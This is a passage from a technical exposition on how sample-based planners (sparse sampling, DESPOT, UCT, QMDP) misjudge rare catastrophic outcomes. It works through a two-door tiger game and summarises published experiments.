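To estimate a catastrophe's probability $p$ with a small relative error, the number of samples $N$ has to be much larger than $1/p$. With $N=1/p$, the typical error is as large as $p$ itself. Reducing the error to 10% of $p$ takes $100/p$ samples. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) calculates that estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 1% would take $10^{10}$ simulations.

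Innes and Ramamoorthy also tested a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. It never crashed in 10,000 ordinary simulations. A method that steers the simulations toward failures estimated the probability of a crash at about $5\times10^{-15}$, so an estimate of zero was accurate enough for almost any purpose. But 10,000 ordinary simulations would also have produced no crashes nine times out of ten if the true risk had been 1 in 100,000.

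A planner can often manage with much less precision, because it only has to choose the better action. Suppose a risky action gains $G$ if all goes well and loses $L$ if the rare hypothesis is true. Declining the gamble is better when $pL$ exceeds roughly $G$, that is, when $p$ exceeds roughly $G/L$. To sample a hypothesis just above this threshold, the planner needs $N$ to be at least on the order of $1/p$, or about $L/G$, and several times that to sample it reliably.

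In the two-door game, opening the right door gains 10 and risks 10,000, so $L/G$ is 1,000 and a budget of 500 samples can't catch every risk that matters. If the tiger caused a loss of 1,000,000, the ratio would be 100,000. An exact planner can handle the larger loss with the same calculation, but a planner that samples in proportion to probability needs more draws as the loss grows, because less likely hypotheses begin to matter to the decision.

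### The two-door game with 500 draws

At the start of the game, a planner that draws 500 models has less than a 1% chance of drawing none with the tiger on the right, so it almost always listens first. After one reassuring sound, the chance of a tiger there is 1 in 562. Opening the right door still has an expected value of −7.81, whereas listening further and then acting well is worth about 6.6. If the planner now draws 500 fresh models, it has a 41% chance of drawing none with the tiger on the right. When that happens, it values opening the door at 10 and further listening at no more than 9, so it opens the door.

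If even one of the 500 draws is dangerous, the planner values opening at about −10 and keeps listening, so its decision depends only on whether it draws a dangerous hypothesis at least once.

After two reassuring sounds, the planner misses the danger 85% of the time, but opening the door then lowers expected return by only 1.16 compared with listening again. Most of the loss comes one sound earlier, when the catastrophic hypothesis is already rare enough to miss but still matters to the decision.

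A planner that draws 500 models before every decision and otherwise plans perfectly opens the right door as soon as a set of draws contains no tiger there. Like the best policy, it opens the left door when alarming sounds lead by five. It opens the right door on the tiger in about 1 round in 970, and its expected return is about −2.7. The best policy does so in 1 round in 18,000 and has an expected return of 5.1. With 32 draws, the planner's expected return falls to about −74, not much better than opening the door without listening. With 10,000 draws, it is within half a point of the best policy's.

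Experiments by Luo and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their repeated, discounted version of the game, DESPOT averaged −2.20 ± 1.78 with 500 scenarios. A scenario is a sampled starting state together with fixed random numbers that determine every later chance event. DESPOT came closer to an optimal policy as the number of scenarios grew, but still fell short at 500. A variant that sampled the dangerous state more often was close to optimal with 32 scenarios.

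### Planning again at every step

The two-door game also shows why an agent that replans is more exposed than an agent that plans once. Each new plan uses a new sample, and each sample is another opportunity to miss the danger. If the dangerous action stays available and the belief stays the same, the chance of at least one miss in $T$ plans is

$$1-\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)^T$$

With $p=0.001$ and $N=1{,}000$, a single plan misses the hypothesis 37% of the time. At least one of ten successive plans misses it about 99% of the time.

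If the action leads to a trap, missing the danger in one plan is enough to leave the agent stuck, even if the agent saw it in the other nine. Overestimating the danger often does less harm. A planner that samples the tiger too often will usually listen once more than it needs to and lose 1 unit of reward. But an agent can also lose a valuable opportunity forever by declining it once.

Once $N$ is well above $1/p$, guarding against a miss over many more plans takes fairly few extra draws per plan. To keep the chance of any miss in ten plans below 5%, the planner in this example needs about 5,300 draws per plan. For a thousand plans, it needs about 9,900 per plan, less than twice as many, because the chance of a miss falls exponentially with $N$.

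The calculation assumes fresh, independent draws for each plan. If the planner kept the same 1,000 models throughout, the chance of a miss would stay at 37% no matter how many times it replanned, but an agent whose sample missed the catastrophe would overlook it in every plan. Reassuring evidence lowers $p$, which makes misses more frequent but less harmful on average, while alarming evidence has the opposite effect.

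### What sparse sampling guarantees

The arithmetic so far concerns one hypothesis and one risky action. To guarantee something about whole plans, a planner needs enough samples to compare every action at every step. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) proved that a finite number is enough, even with infinitely many states.

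Their algorithm starts from the current state and simulates each of the $k$ actions $C$ times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of $H$ steps. Then it works back up the tree, averaging over the $C$ outcomes of each action and taking the best action at each state. The tree has on the order of $(kC)^H$ nodes. For a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every state, Kearns and colleagues give

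$$C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\eta^2}\left(2H\log\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\eta^2}+\log\frac{R_{\max}}{\eta}\right), \qquad H = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\eta}{V_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty, $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total, and $\eta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/4$. Since a BAMDP is an MDP with infinitely many hyper-states, the result covers Bayes-adaptive planning too, as long as the planner can simulate how its belief changes. Guez and colleagues cite earlier work that applied sparse sampling to beliefs in this way.

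The formula depends on the size of the catastrophic loss, through $V_{\max}^2$, but not on its probability. A loss ten times as large therefore requires at least a hundred times as many samples at each node. For the repeated two-door game, with a discount factor of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, equal to the penalty for listening once, the formula gives a depth of 382 steps and about $3.6\times10^{21}$ samples per action at each node. The whole tree would have about $10^{8{,}400}$ nodes.

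The number is so large partly because the guarantee has to hold for any distribution of outcomes, at every node at once. It is also large because measuring a danger's effect precisely takes many more samples than noticing the danger. After one reassuring sound, about 1,700 draws give a 95% chance of including the tiger on the right at least once. Estimating the value of opening the door, with a standard deviation of 1 in the estimate, takes about 178,000 draws.

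Kearns and colleagues explain their result by observing that a small sample can describe the distribution of next states very poorly and still estimate their average value well. That works well if no single outcome dominates the average. In the two-door game, one rare outcome accounts for nearly all of the expected loss, so a sample without it also gives a poor estimate of the average.

They also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that relies only on a simulator must call it a number of times that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their example is a branching maze with a single reward behind one of its exits. The maze is deterministic, so the difficulty is finding the right sequence of actions, and the difficulty of sampling rare events is additional.

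### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Choosing between plans introduces another error, because the planner samples first and then picks the plan with the highest estimate. This favours plans whose dangers happened not to turn up in the samples. If the planner fixed a plan before sampling, its estimate for that plan would be right on average.

Suppose an agent has heard one reassuring sound and must now either open the right-hand door or walk away with nothing. Opening is worth −7.81 and walking away is worth 0. With 500 draws, the planner has a 41% chance of never sampling a tiger behind that door, in which case it values opening at 10 and opens. Otherwise it walks away. The average estimated value of its chosen plan is 4.1, while the average true value is −3.2. The estimate for opening was unbiased and the estimate for walking away was exact, so the overestimate comes entirely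 from picking the option with the higher estimate.

More options make the problem worse, because the planner is more likely to find one that looks better in its sample than it is. If there are ten doors like this one, each with an independent 1 in 562 chance of hiding a tiger, the planner's sample misses the possible tiger behind any particular door 41% of the time, but at least one of the ten doors looks perfectly safe 99.5% of the time.

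A guarantee for the chosen plan therefore has to cover every plan the planner could have chosen. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved guarantees of this kind for partially observable problems in an earlier paper, *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. They showed that a finite amount of simulated data can be enough to pick a near-best strategy from a restricted class, even if the problem is infinitely large.

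### DESPOT and its bound

DESPOT builds on this idea but makes the guarantee depend on the size of the plan. The planner draws $K$ scenarios from its belief and fixes the random numbers in advance, so any sequence of actions has exactly one outcome in each scenario. The search tree then contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. It has on the order of $|A|^D K$ nodes instead of $|A|^D|Z|^D$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|Z|$ the number of observations and $D$ the depth.

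All the scenarios share one tree, so the planner has to choose the same action in all scenarios that have produced the same observations, whatever the tiger's position. The estimated value $\hat V_\pi$ of a plan $\pi$ is its average return over the $K$ scenarios, and the plan's size $|\pi|$ is the number of points at which it specifies an action.

Ye and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\tau$, every such plan has a true value of at least

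$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\hat V_\pi-\delta\,V_{\max}}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \text{with}\quad \delta=\frac{|\pi|\ln(KD|A||Z|)+\ln(4/\tau)}{\alpha K}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, as before, and $\alpha$ can be any number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the bound as tight as possible. Because the bound holds for all plans at once, it also holds for the one the planner picks. The guarantee is weaker for larger plans because there are many more of them, so one is more likely to look good by luck.

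We can apply this formula to the two-door game using Ye and colleagues' settings (500 scenarios, a depth of 90 and a discount factor of 0.95) and a confidence of 95%. The theorem requires non-negative rewards, so we add 10,000 to each, which makes $R_{\max}$ 10,010 and the largest possible total 200,200. For the smallest plan that specifies anything, with $|\pi|=1$, $\delta$ is $(4.4+12.5)/(500\alpha)$, and the $\alpha$ that gives the tightest bound is about 0.15. The theorem then guarantees that the plan's true value is no more than about 91,000 below its estimate. The tiger's penalty is only 10,000, so this bound is too loose to rule out an estimate that ignores the tiger completely.

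The discount factor inflates the gap because it allows for a disaster at every step forever. In a single round, the total return can vary by only about 10,000. Using that range reduces the gap to about 4,600, which is still far too large to distinguish −90.1 from 10. Under the formula, reducing the gap in the repeated game to 1 would take about $1.3\times10^{13}$ scenarios.

Ye and colleagues summarise their theory by stating that $K$ of the order of $|\pi|\ln(|\pi||A||Z|)$ is enough if a small, near-optimal plan exists. The summary leaves out the scale of the rewards. A $K$ of that order keeps the error below a fixed fraction of the largest possible total, and in the repeated two-door game even 1% of that total is 2,000. Adding 10,000 to every reward contributes to the problem because it puts a harmless round near the top of the scale. The factor $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ on the estimate then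 removes a share of 200,000 rather than a share of 10.

A planner can perform well even when the bound is empty. With 500 scenarios or fewer, DESPOT matched or beat the other online planners on most of the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues tried. But with so few scenarios, the theorem guarantees nothing about a rare catastrophe.

### What the penalty on plan size can and can't fix

The theorem does suggest a practical remedy. Instead of choosing the plan with the highest estimate, DESPOT maximises

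$$\hat V_\pi - \lambda|\pi|$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty for each action the plan specifies. The user sets it by trial runs. Where the plan specifies nothing, the agent follows a simple default policy. An elaborate branch has to improve the estimate by enough to pay for its own size, which is hard if only a few scenarios reach it.

Ye and colleagues built a small test, Adventurer, to show the effect. A treasure lies four cells away, and each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which gives a reward of −10. The chance of arriving is 1 in 16, so the best plan is to stay put. A sensor reports the treasure's value with 70% accuracy. When the treasure had two possible values, the planner chose correctly in all of 1,000 trials with 500 scenarios each. When it had fifty, the planner chose to drive on in about half of the trials. The sensor readings had split the scenarios among fifty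 branches, and where a branch had only a handful of scenarios, a few lucky journeys made the drive look worthwhile. Without the regularization penalty, the agent's average return was −6.06. With it, the agent always stayed put and scored 0, the optimum.

The same thinning happens in the two-door game, even with only two observations. Of 500 scenarios at the start, about 5 put the tiger on the right, and on average only 0.75 of these also produce a reassuring first sound. 47% of samples contain no such scenario. In those samples, the planner estimates no risk from opening the door after one reassuring sound, although it drew the dangerous hypothesis several times at the root.

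A size penalty can't correct for a sample that leaves out the tiger on the right. In Adventurer, the simplest plan was also the safest, but in the two-door game the simplest plan is to open a door immediately. That takes one action, while careful listening requires a separate instruction for each sequence of sounds. If the sample contains no tiger on the right, opening the right door has both the highest estimate and the smallest size, so the penalty favors the same mistake.

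The penalty can also reduce caution when the sample is accurate. About 72% of scenarios begin with two reassuring sounds, after which listening again gains 1.16, so the third listen adds roughly 0.83 to the plan's value. It also adds at least two actions, one for each sound the agent might hear. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.4 therefore makes the planner skip the third listen, unless the default policy can take over the later decisions without a penalty. Ye and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and a value of 1 would make the agent open the door after two reassuring sounds instead of three.

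## Does tree search reduce the sampling error or add to it?

The miss probabilities calculated so far assume that every sampled model tests the risky action. Tree search instead uses the results of earlier simulations to choose which action to try next. This makes it less likely to miss a danger behind an action that looks good, because that action gets most of the simulations. But if a catastrophe appears early, the search may drop the action before its average can recover, and the planner then refuses a risk worth taking. Tree search can also undervalue investigation, since few simulations reach the situations in which an unlikely warning would have helped.

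### Attractive actions get most of the tests

In the two-door game, after one reassuring sound, the chance of a tiger on the right is 1 in 562, and the exact planner keeps listening. If a planner divided 500 simulations evenly among the three actions, 167 would open the right door, and the chance that none of them sampled a tiger there would be 74%. But the door looks attractive until a tiger appears, so a tree search might open it in 480 of the 500 simulations. The chance of missing the tiger would then be 43%, close to the 41% if all 500 opened that door.

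Tree search corrects overestimates because it keeps testing the action that looks best. If the tiger first appears on the 200th try, the door's average falls from 10 to −40 and the search switches to another action. The search is less likely to correct underestimates, because it runs fewer tests on an action that looks worse than it is.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described this asymmetry in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats successful actions becomes biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and unfamiliar ones. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never approach another one, even a cold one.

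The same bias arises in plain averages, without any psychology. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that each option's average is too low in expectation if the selection rule meets two conditions. A better average must never make an option less likely to be selected, and the results of an unselected option must not affect the choice among the others. Greedy selection and a close relative of the UCT rule both meet these conditions.

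Two fair coins show the effect. We toss each coin once, scoring 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then toss the one with the higher score again, choosing the first coin if they tie. The expected average for each coin is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. A coin that starts with heads usually gets a second toss, which tends to lower its average toward 0.5, while a coin that starts with tails often stays at 0.

The bias can arise even though UCT never abandons an action completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that taking fewer samples after a bad start is enough to cause it. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141, and the bias grows in proportion to the standard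 deviation.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias. If $\hat\mu$ is an action's average and $n$ is the number of times the search tried it, then

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, n)}{E[n]}$$

The bias is negative whenever higher averages are associated with more tries. Shin and colleagues point out that this holds for an option fixed in advance. Picking the option with the best average pushes the estimate upward, as it did for the chosen plan in the two-door game, so the net bias can be negative or positive.

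### Does the bias make a planner too cautious?

Suppose the agent has heard two reassuring sounds and must either open the right door, which is worth 6.85, or walk away with nothing. The planner has 500 simulations, and it drops the door permanently if the door's average falls to zero or below. In 85% of searches no tiger appears, and the planner values the door at 10. In the rest, the estimate stays where it was when the tiger appeared, at −991 if that was the tenth try and −90 if it was the hundredth. The average over all searches is about −11. Most searches therefore overestimate the door even though the average estimate is far too low. (Denrell also proved that most estimates end up too low, but only for symmetric payoffs, which rules out rare disasters.)

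The early drop doesn't change any decisions here. One tiger in 1,000 tries or fewer makes the average negative, so a planner that used all 500 simulations on the door regardless would refuse it in the same 15% of searches. With 10,000 simulations, the two methods differ:

| Situation | Value of opening | Simulations | Refusals if the planner always completes the sample | Refusals if it drops the door early |
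|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reassuring sound | −7.81 | 500 | 59% | 59% |
| One reassuring sound | −7.81 | 10,000 | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Two reassuring sounds | 6.85 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| Two reassuring sounds | 6.85 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 31% |

With the larger budget, dropping the door early makes the planner slightly safer when the door is a bad bet and much too cautious when it is a good one. The wrong refusals lower expected return by about 2.2 per decision. This is the best argument that sample-based planners can overweight a rare catastrophe, and it applies once the budget is large enough for a complete sample to give an early disaster its proper weight.

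Two things limit this effect. First, only a simulated agent met the tiger, so the real agent's belief hasn't changed. If the door is still available at the next step, a new search starts without the bad average, and the agent will probably accept. It refuses permanently only if it loses the opportunity or has bad luck in search after search. Second, UCT eventually retries a neglected action, though this can take a very long time.

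### Why the exploration constant has to match the range of rewards

How soon UCT returns to the door depends on the exploration constant $c$. Suppose the tiger appears on the 100th try, leaving the door with an average of −90. With $c=10$, about the size of the ordinary rewards, the door's bonus would not make up the difference until about $10^{3{,}500}$ simulations. With $c=10{,}010$, the full range of rewards for opening the right door, the bonus is about 3,000 after 10,000 simulations, so the search returns quickly.

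The bonus is meant to cover the plausible error in an average. The average of $n$ returns with range $R$ can be off by an amount proportional to $R/\sqrt{n}$, so $c$ has to grow in proportion to $R$. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) describes a threshold for a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1. If $c$ is above about 0.71, the total loss from choosing inferior options grows only logarithmically with the number of tries. Below that, in some problems it grows as a power of the number of tries, and with $c=0$ the learner can abandon the best option forever. The threshold scales with $R$, so for the right-hand door it is about 7,100.

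A constant that large is expensive. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the number of tries given to an inferior option approaches

$$\frac{c^2 \log N}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between its value and the best option's. After one reassuring sound, opening the door is worse than walking away by 7.81. With $c=10{,}010$, the search would need nearly 30 million simulations before it clearly favored walking away. A loss ten times as large would require about a hundred times as many. Wang and colleagues also find a direct trade-off between the two problems: in a long run, halving the bias relative to the standard error takes about four times as many tries of inferior options. (The best option, if there is only one, has a much smaller bias.)

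In a tree, excessive exploration also distorts the values of earlier actions. UCT values listening by averaging the returns of all simulations that listened first, including those that then tried bad actions. If $c$ is far too large for the budget, those later choices are close to random. An agent that listens once and then picks among the three actions at random has an expected return of −96, which is worse than the −90.1 for opening the right door at once. A planner that explored this way would not choose to listen, even if its sample contained the tiger in exactly the correct proportion.

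If the exploration constant is too small, the search can keep favoring the actions that looked best in early simulations. A constant that is too large can make it underestimate the value of information. The right constant also differs between parts of the tree, because only some of them contain a possible catastrophe.

### Warnings that few simulations reach

Even with a well-chosen constant, the search has the least data on what to do after an unlikely warning. Suppose all 10,000 simulations of the two-door game begin by listening five times. Only about 45 of them produce five alarming sounds in a row. In 44 of these the tiger is on the right, so the agent should open the left door after this warning, for an expected reward of about 8. The agent benefits from heeding the warning by collecting this reward, but the search must estimate it from 45 simulations, or from two or three with a budget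 of 500.

To find out, the search has to try the other actions there too. One simulation that opens the right door after five alarms will almost certainly lose 10,000. That loss lowers the estimated value of listening by 1 when averaged over 10,000 simulations that began by listening, and by 20 when averaged over 500. A drop of 20 is more than the agent can ever gain by opening the correct door. The planner then undervalues listening because of a mistake that a real agent would not make.

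If the alarms actually sound, the next search starts from that point and uses its whole budget there, so the agent may still respond well. Sparse sampling mainly affects the earlier decision about whether to listen, and an agent that undervalues listening may never hear the alarms.

### Experiments with rare disasters

Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer tested these difficulties directly in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (2017). Their first problem was a repeated choice between two options, one with a usual penalty of about 30 and the other about 70. In the hard version, each option also had a 10% chance of a 1,000 penalty, which the easy version left out. They applied the single-decision form of the UCT rule with a constant of 50, chosen to suit the easy version, and one of 400, chosen to suit the hard version. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of up to 10,000 plays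 each.

Each constant did poorly in the version it wasn't chosen for. In the hard version, the rule with $c=50$ selected the better option only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Early luck can decide which option looks better, because the disasters raise the standard deviation of the better option's cost from about 4 to about 290, while the difference between the options only falls from 40 to 36. Missed disasters can't explain the result, since a 10% event occurs often in thousands of plays.

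This result is consistent with the hot stove effect. In one run in ten, the better option loses 1,000 on its first play. With $c=50$, the rule would then not select that option again for more than $10^{120}$ plays, assuming the other option shows its usual average of about −163. With $c=400$, the rule would select it again within a few hundred plays.

Kim and colleagues proposed three remedies:

- An adaptive constant. The planner has a small and a large constant available, keeps track of how well each has performed, and favors the better one. In a tree it can do this separately at every decision point.
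- Thompson sampling with a mixture model. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each option from the planner's belief and picks the highest. The modified version models ordinary results and catastrophes as separate groups, then combines them according to their estimated frequencies.
- Splitting. When a simulation comes close to a catastrophe, the planner copies it and continues each copy independently. It records the average result of the copies, so it sees more near-disasters without counting them as more likely than they are.

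The adaptive constant performed close to the better of its two constants in both the easy and hard versions. It did better than either when only the cheaper option carried a risk, a 1% chance of losing 1,000. That option was still better on average, costing about 40 against 70, but one early loss of 1,000 could lead a planner with a small constant to avoid it. The adaptive constant also outperformed a single constant optimised for that problem. Over a wide range of costs and probabilities, the adaptive constant and the mixture model each beat the standard methods in roughly three-quarters of settings, though the small constant was often slightly better when only one option carried a risk.

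The second task was a minefield, a seven-by-five grid that a rover crosses by moving up or right. About a tenth of the squares contained mines, each with a chance of up to 10% of exploding. An explosion carried a penalty of 10,000, while an ordinary move carried an average penalty of between 10 and 110. UCT with a constant of 100 fell far short of the optimal return even with the largest simulation budgets. A constant of 10,000 did about as well as the new methods when the budget was large, but the adaptive constant and the mixture model did better when it was small.

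In the third task, one of five unmanned aircraft loses its GPS signal and must choose a new route. It gains 100 for each waypoint, loses 0.5 per time step, and loses 10,000 if it comes too close to another aircraft. The planner was POMCP with six different rules for choosing actions. The table gives each rule's return relative to the mean of all six, so −0.72 is 72% below the mean. The last column gives the improvement when Kim and colleagues added splitting at 500 and 200 feet from another aircraft.

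| Rule for choosing actions | Relative return | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 100 | −0.72 | 7% |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −0.15 | 2% |
| Constant of 10,000 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Best single constant | 0.18 | not tested |
| Adaptive constant | 0.24 | 16% |
| Thompson sampling with a mixture | 0.28 | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes from matching the constant to the size of the disaster, and the more elaborate rules add less. The scores combine waypoints with near-collisions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from greater safety.

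All these remedies require knowing something about the catastrophe beforehand. The two constants come from the range of rewards with and without it. The mixture model starts with a catastrophe group centered on the exact size of the loss. The user also has to choose the splitting distances, and Kim and colleagues found that the results are sensitive to them. The first two remedies also don't supply missing samples. With the settings in the paper, 100 ordinary results in a row reduce the mixture model's estimate of a catastrophe's frequency to about 1 in 10,000, so the model soon gives little weight to a danger that hasn't appeared.

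The experiments also differ from Bayes-adaptive planning in that the planner's simulator always follows the correct rules, and the disasters are chance events within them. In the aircraft task, the agent is unsure of its position but not of how the world works. This makes little difference for a single decision, because a search that meets a loss in 1 simulation out of 100 gets the same statistics whether the cause is bad luck or a dangerous model. But splitting requires simulations to approach the disaster gradually. In the two-door game, every copy of a simulation keeps the tiger where root sampling put it, so copying simulations near the right door would produce more safe openings from the safe model and no new encounters with the tiger.

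### Good branches that look bad and traps that look good

Some failures of tree search don't need rare events at all. The chain from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, with its best reward at the far end, is a known environment, and UCT is slow there because the delay compounds at every step. With $D$ steps, stopping now looks better than continuing by at least $1/D$ until the search has found the final reward. The search continues down the chain only when the bonus covers that gap. If the next point along needs $n$ visits, the present one therefore needs at least

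$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{2D^2}\right)$$

visits, and the same applies one step earlier, with that much larger number in place of $n$.

A more exploratory bonus only partly solves the problem. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* analyses a bonus proportional to $N^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$, the form that Shah and colleagues later used in their repaired convergence proof. With this bonus, a chain of 20 steps needs at least $10^{156{,}837}$ simulations. In the paper's safer alternative, the bonus grows exponentially with the depth remaining below each decision. This rules out the worst delays, but the search then divides its effort almost evenly between the first actions for a time exponential in the depth, even when one is obviously better. For a cautious agent, the worrying case is a long investigation that is useful only once it is complete, since every shorter version looks worse than acting now.

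Tree search can also overlook a disaster that is certain to follow. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied this in chess, where the rules are known and nothing is random. They define a trap of level $k$ as a position from which the opponent has a winning strategy $k$ moves long. Shallow traps are common in grandmaster games. After 47 moves, counting both sides, about 12% of the games they examined had reached a position where the player to move could fall into one.

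They compared UCT's estimate for the move into a trap with its estimate for the best move, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss:

| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT could barely distinguish a lost game from its preferred move. It may not have tried the trap often enough, so Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap so that every simulation went through it. UCT then recognised level-3 traps quickly. For level-5 traps, its estimate stayed above −0.15, even with ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needs to find the forced loss. For level-7 traps, it found the loss in some runs but not in others, and nearly 95% of its simulations went deeper than the seven moves that mattered.

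Part of this difficulty is specific to games with an opponent. The opponent will choose the winning reply, so an average over many replies understates the danger until the search has concentrated on that one. In Bayes-adaptive planning, chance and the unknown model determine what happens next, and averaging over them is correct. But averaging over the agent's own later choices causes a similar error, because the agent would pick its best action. If escaping a danger, or identifying it in time, takes one exact sequence of actions, UCT averages that sequence with failed attempts and values the escape too low.

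## When does a planner with too few models act like an optimist, and when like a greedy agent?

An optimist acts as if a favourable hypothesis were true. A greedy agent takes whichever action looks best on its current estimates, without giving up any reward to gain information. An optimist may therefore try an action with a poor average in the hope that it turns out well, which a greedy agent would not do. But a planner that samples only harmless models behaves like both at once.

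### When every sampled model is harmless

Suppose a planner has sampled $N$ models and must choose one final action. Let $Q_i(a)$ be the return from action $a$ if model $i$ is true. Within the sample, the most that information could be worth is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_a Q_i(a)\;-\;\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i(a)$$

The first term is the average return if the agent learns which model is true before choosing. The second is the highest average return it can get without learning anything. If the same action is best in every sampled model, the two terms are equal and information has no value. A planner therefore has a reason to investigate only if the best action differs between its sampled models.

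In the two-door game, 72% of samples of 32 models contain only models with the tiger on the left. With such a sample, opening the right door has an estimated value of 10, and so does learning where the tiger is and then opening the other door. The planner therefore estimates no risk in opening the right door and no benefit from listening first. An optimist would open the right door because it assumes that the tiger is on the left, and a greedy agent with the same sample would open it because the door's estimated value is 10.

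If just one of the 32 models puts the tiger on the right, perfect information is worth 106.6 within the sample, close to the true value of 100.1. The planner then listens, so it is neither optimistic nor greedy. The same algorithm with the same belief can behave either way, depending on which models it draws.

A planner that misses a good hypothesis is greedy but too pessimistic. Suppose a box takes 10 points to open and has a 1% chance of containing 10,000. Opening it gains 90 points on average, but a planner with 32 models misses the prize 72% of the time and leaves the box shut. It is still greedy because it wouldn't give up even 1 point to look inside first. A planner that misses a bad hypothesis is just as unwilling to investigate, but it looks like an optimist.

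### The two-door game under six planners

Several simple planners use a belief without planning for how it will change. The table compares five of them with the Bayes-optimal plan. As before, the round ends only when the agent opens a door. The last column shows what each planner would do first if it could also walk away for a reward of 0.

| Planner | First action | Opens the right door at | Expected return | First action if it could walk away |
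|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely model | Opens right | No sounds | −90.1 | Opens right |
| One random model | Opens right (99%) or left (1%) | No sounds | −90.2 | Opens right (99%) or left (1%) |
| Averaged model, belief held fixed | Opens right | No sounds | −90.1 | Walks away |
| Greedy for one step, exact belief | Listens | Two net reassuring sounds | 3.9 | Walks away |
| Each model solved separately, then averaged | Listens | Three net reassuring sounds | 5.1 | Listens |
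| Bayes-optimal | Listens | Three net reassuring sounds | 5.1 | Listens |

The first two planners act on a single model. Each model fixes where the tiger is, so under any one of them listening lowers the reward by 1 and gives no new information. Thompson sampling, which draws the model at random, is the case $N=1$. Occasionally it draws the model with the tiger on the right, and the planner then opens the left door, where the tiger almost certainly is.

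The third planner solves the mean MDP. It opens the right door only because it has to open one eventually, and it would leave instead if that action were available.

The fourth planner has the exact belief but looks only one step ahead. At the start, it compares −1 for listening with −90.1 and −98.9 for the doors, so it listens. It doesn't count the information as a benefit; listening is simply the least costly thing to do. But it still hears the sounds and updates its belief. After one reassuring sound, the right door is worth −7.81 and the planner listens again. After two, the door is worth 6.85 and the planner opens it. (It opens the left door when alarming sounds lead by four.)

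In this game, keeping the unlikely hypothesis matters more than planning far ahead. This greedy agent opens the right door on the tiger in about 1 round in 3,200. The planner that draws 500 models before each decision and otherwise plans perfectly does so in about 1 round in 970, and its expected return is −2.7 instead of 3.9.

If the greedy agent could walk away, it would do so immediately and receive 0, although listening first is worth at least 5.1. It would avoid the tiger but miss that gain. A greedy agent also misses an opportunity in the bandit problem on which Guez and colleagues checked BAMCP. It takes a sure reward of 0.5 over an uncertain option that it expects to yield 1 about 47% of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the uncertain option, because it may be better than expected and the agent can switch back if it isn't.

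When it can walk away, a greedy agent with the exact belief doesn't open the right door. It opens the door only if its belief no longer includes the hypothesis that makes the door dangerous, so greed alone doesn't explain why a planner would open it.

### Solving each model as if it were known

The fifth planner solves every model separately and averages the results:

$$Q(b,a)=\sum_m b(m)\,Q_m(a)$$

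Here $Q_m(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting perfectly, knowing that model $m$ is true. The method is called QMDP. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes its main assumption, that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step, and notes that its values are upper bounds on the true ones. QMDP is therefore optimistic about what the agent will soon know, even though it weights every model correctly.

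In the two-door game, this optimism happens to help. QMDP values listening at 9 because it assumes that the tiger's position will be known afterward, giving a reward of 10. Opening the right-hand door is worth more than 9 only once reassuring sounds outnumber alarming ones by at least three, so QMDP stops listening and opens that door at the same point as the best policy. It opens the left-hand door when alarming sounds lead by six, while the best policy does so at five. This difference lowers QMDP's expected return by less than 0.001.

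QMDP would assign the same benefit to an action that reveals nothing. Suppose the agent could also wait, for a penalty of 0.5. QMDP would value waiting at 9.5, choose it over listening, and wait forever because its belief never changes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that, in general, QMDP doesn't account for how future observations might improve later decisions.

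*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) gives a more realistic case, in which a drone searches a three-by-three grid for a car. The drone can move to a neighbouring cell for a penalty of 1, or climb for a penalty of 2 and see the whole grid. A planner that expects to know the car's location after its next step has no reason to accept the larger penalty for climbing.

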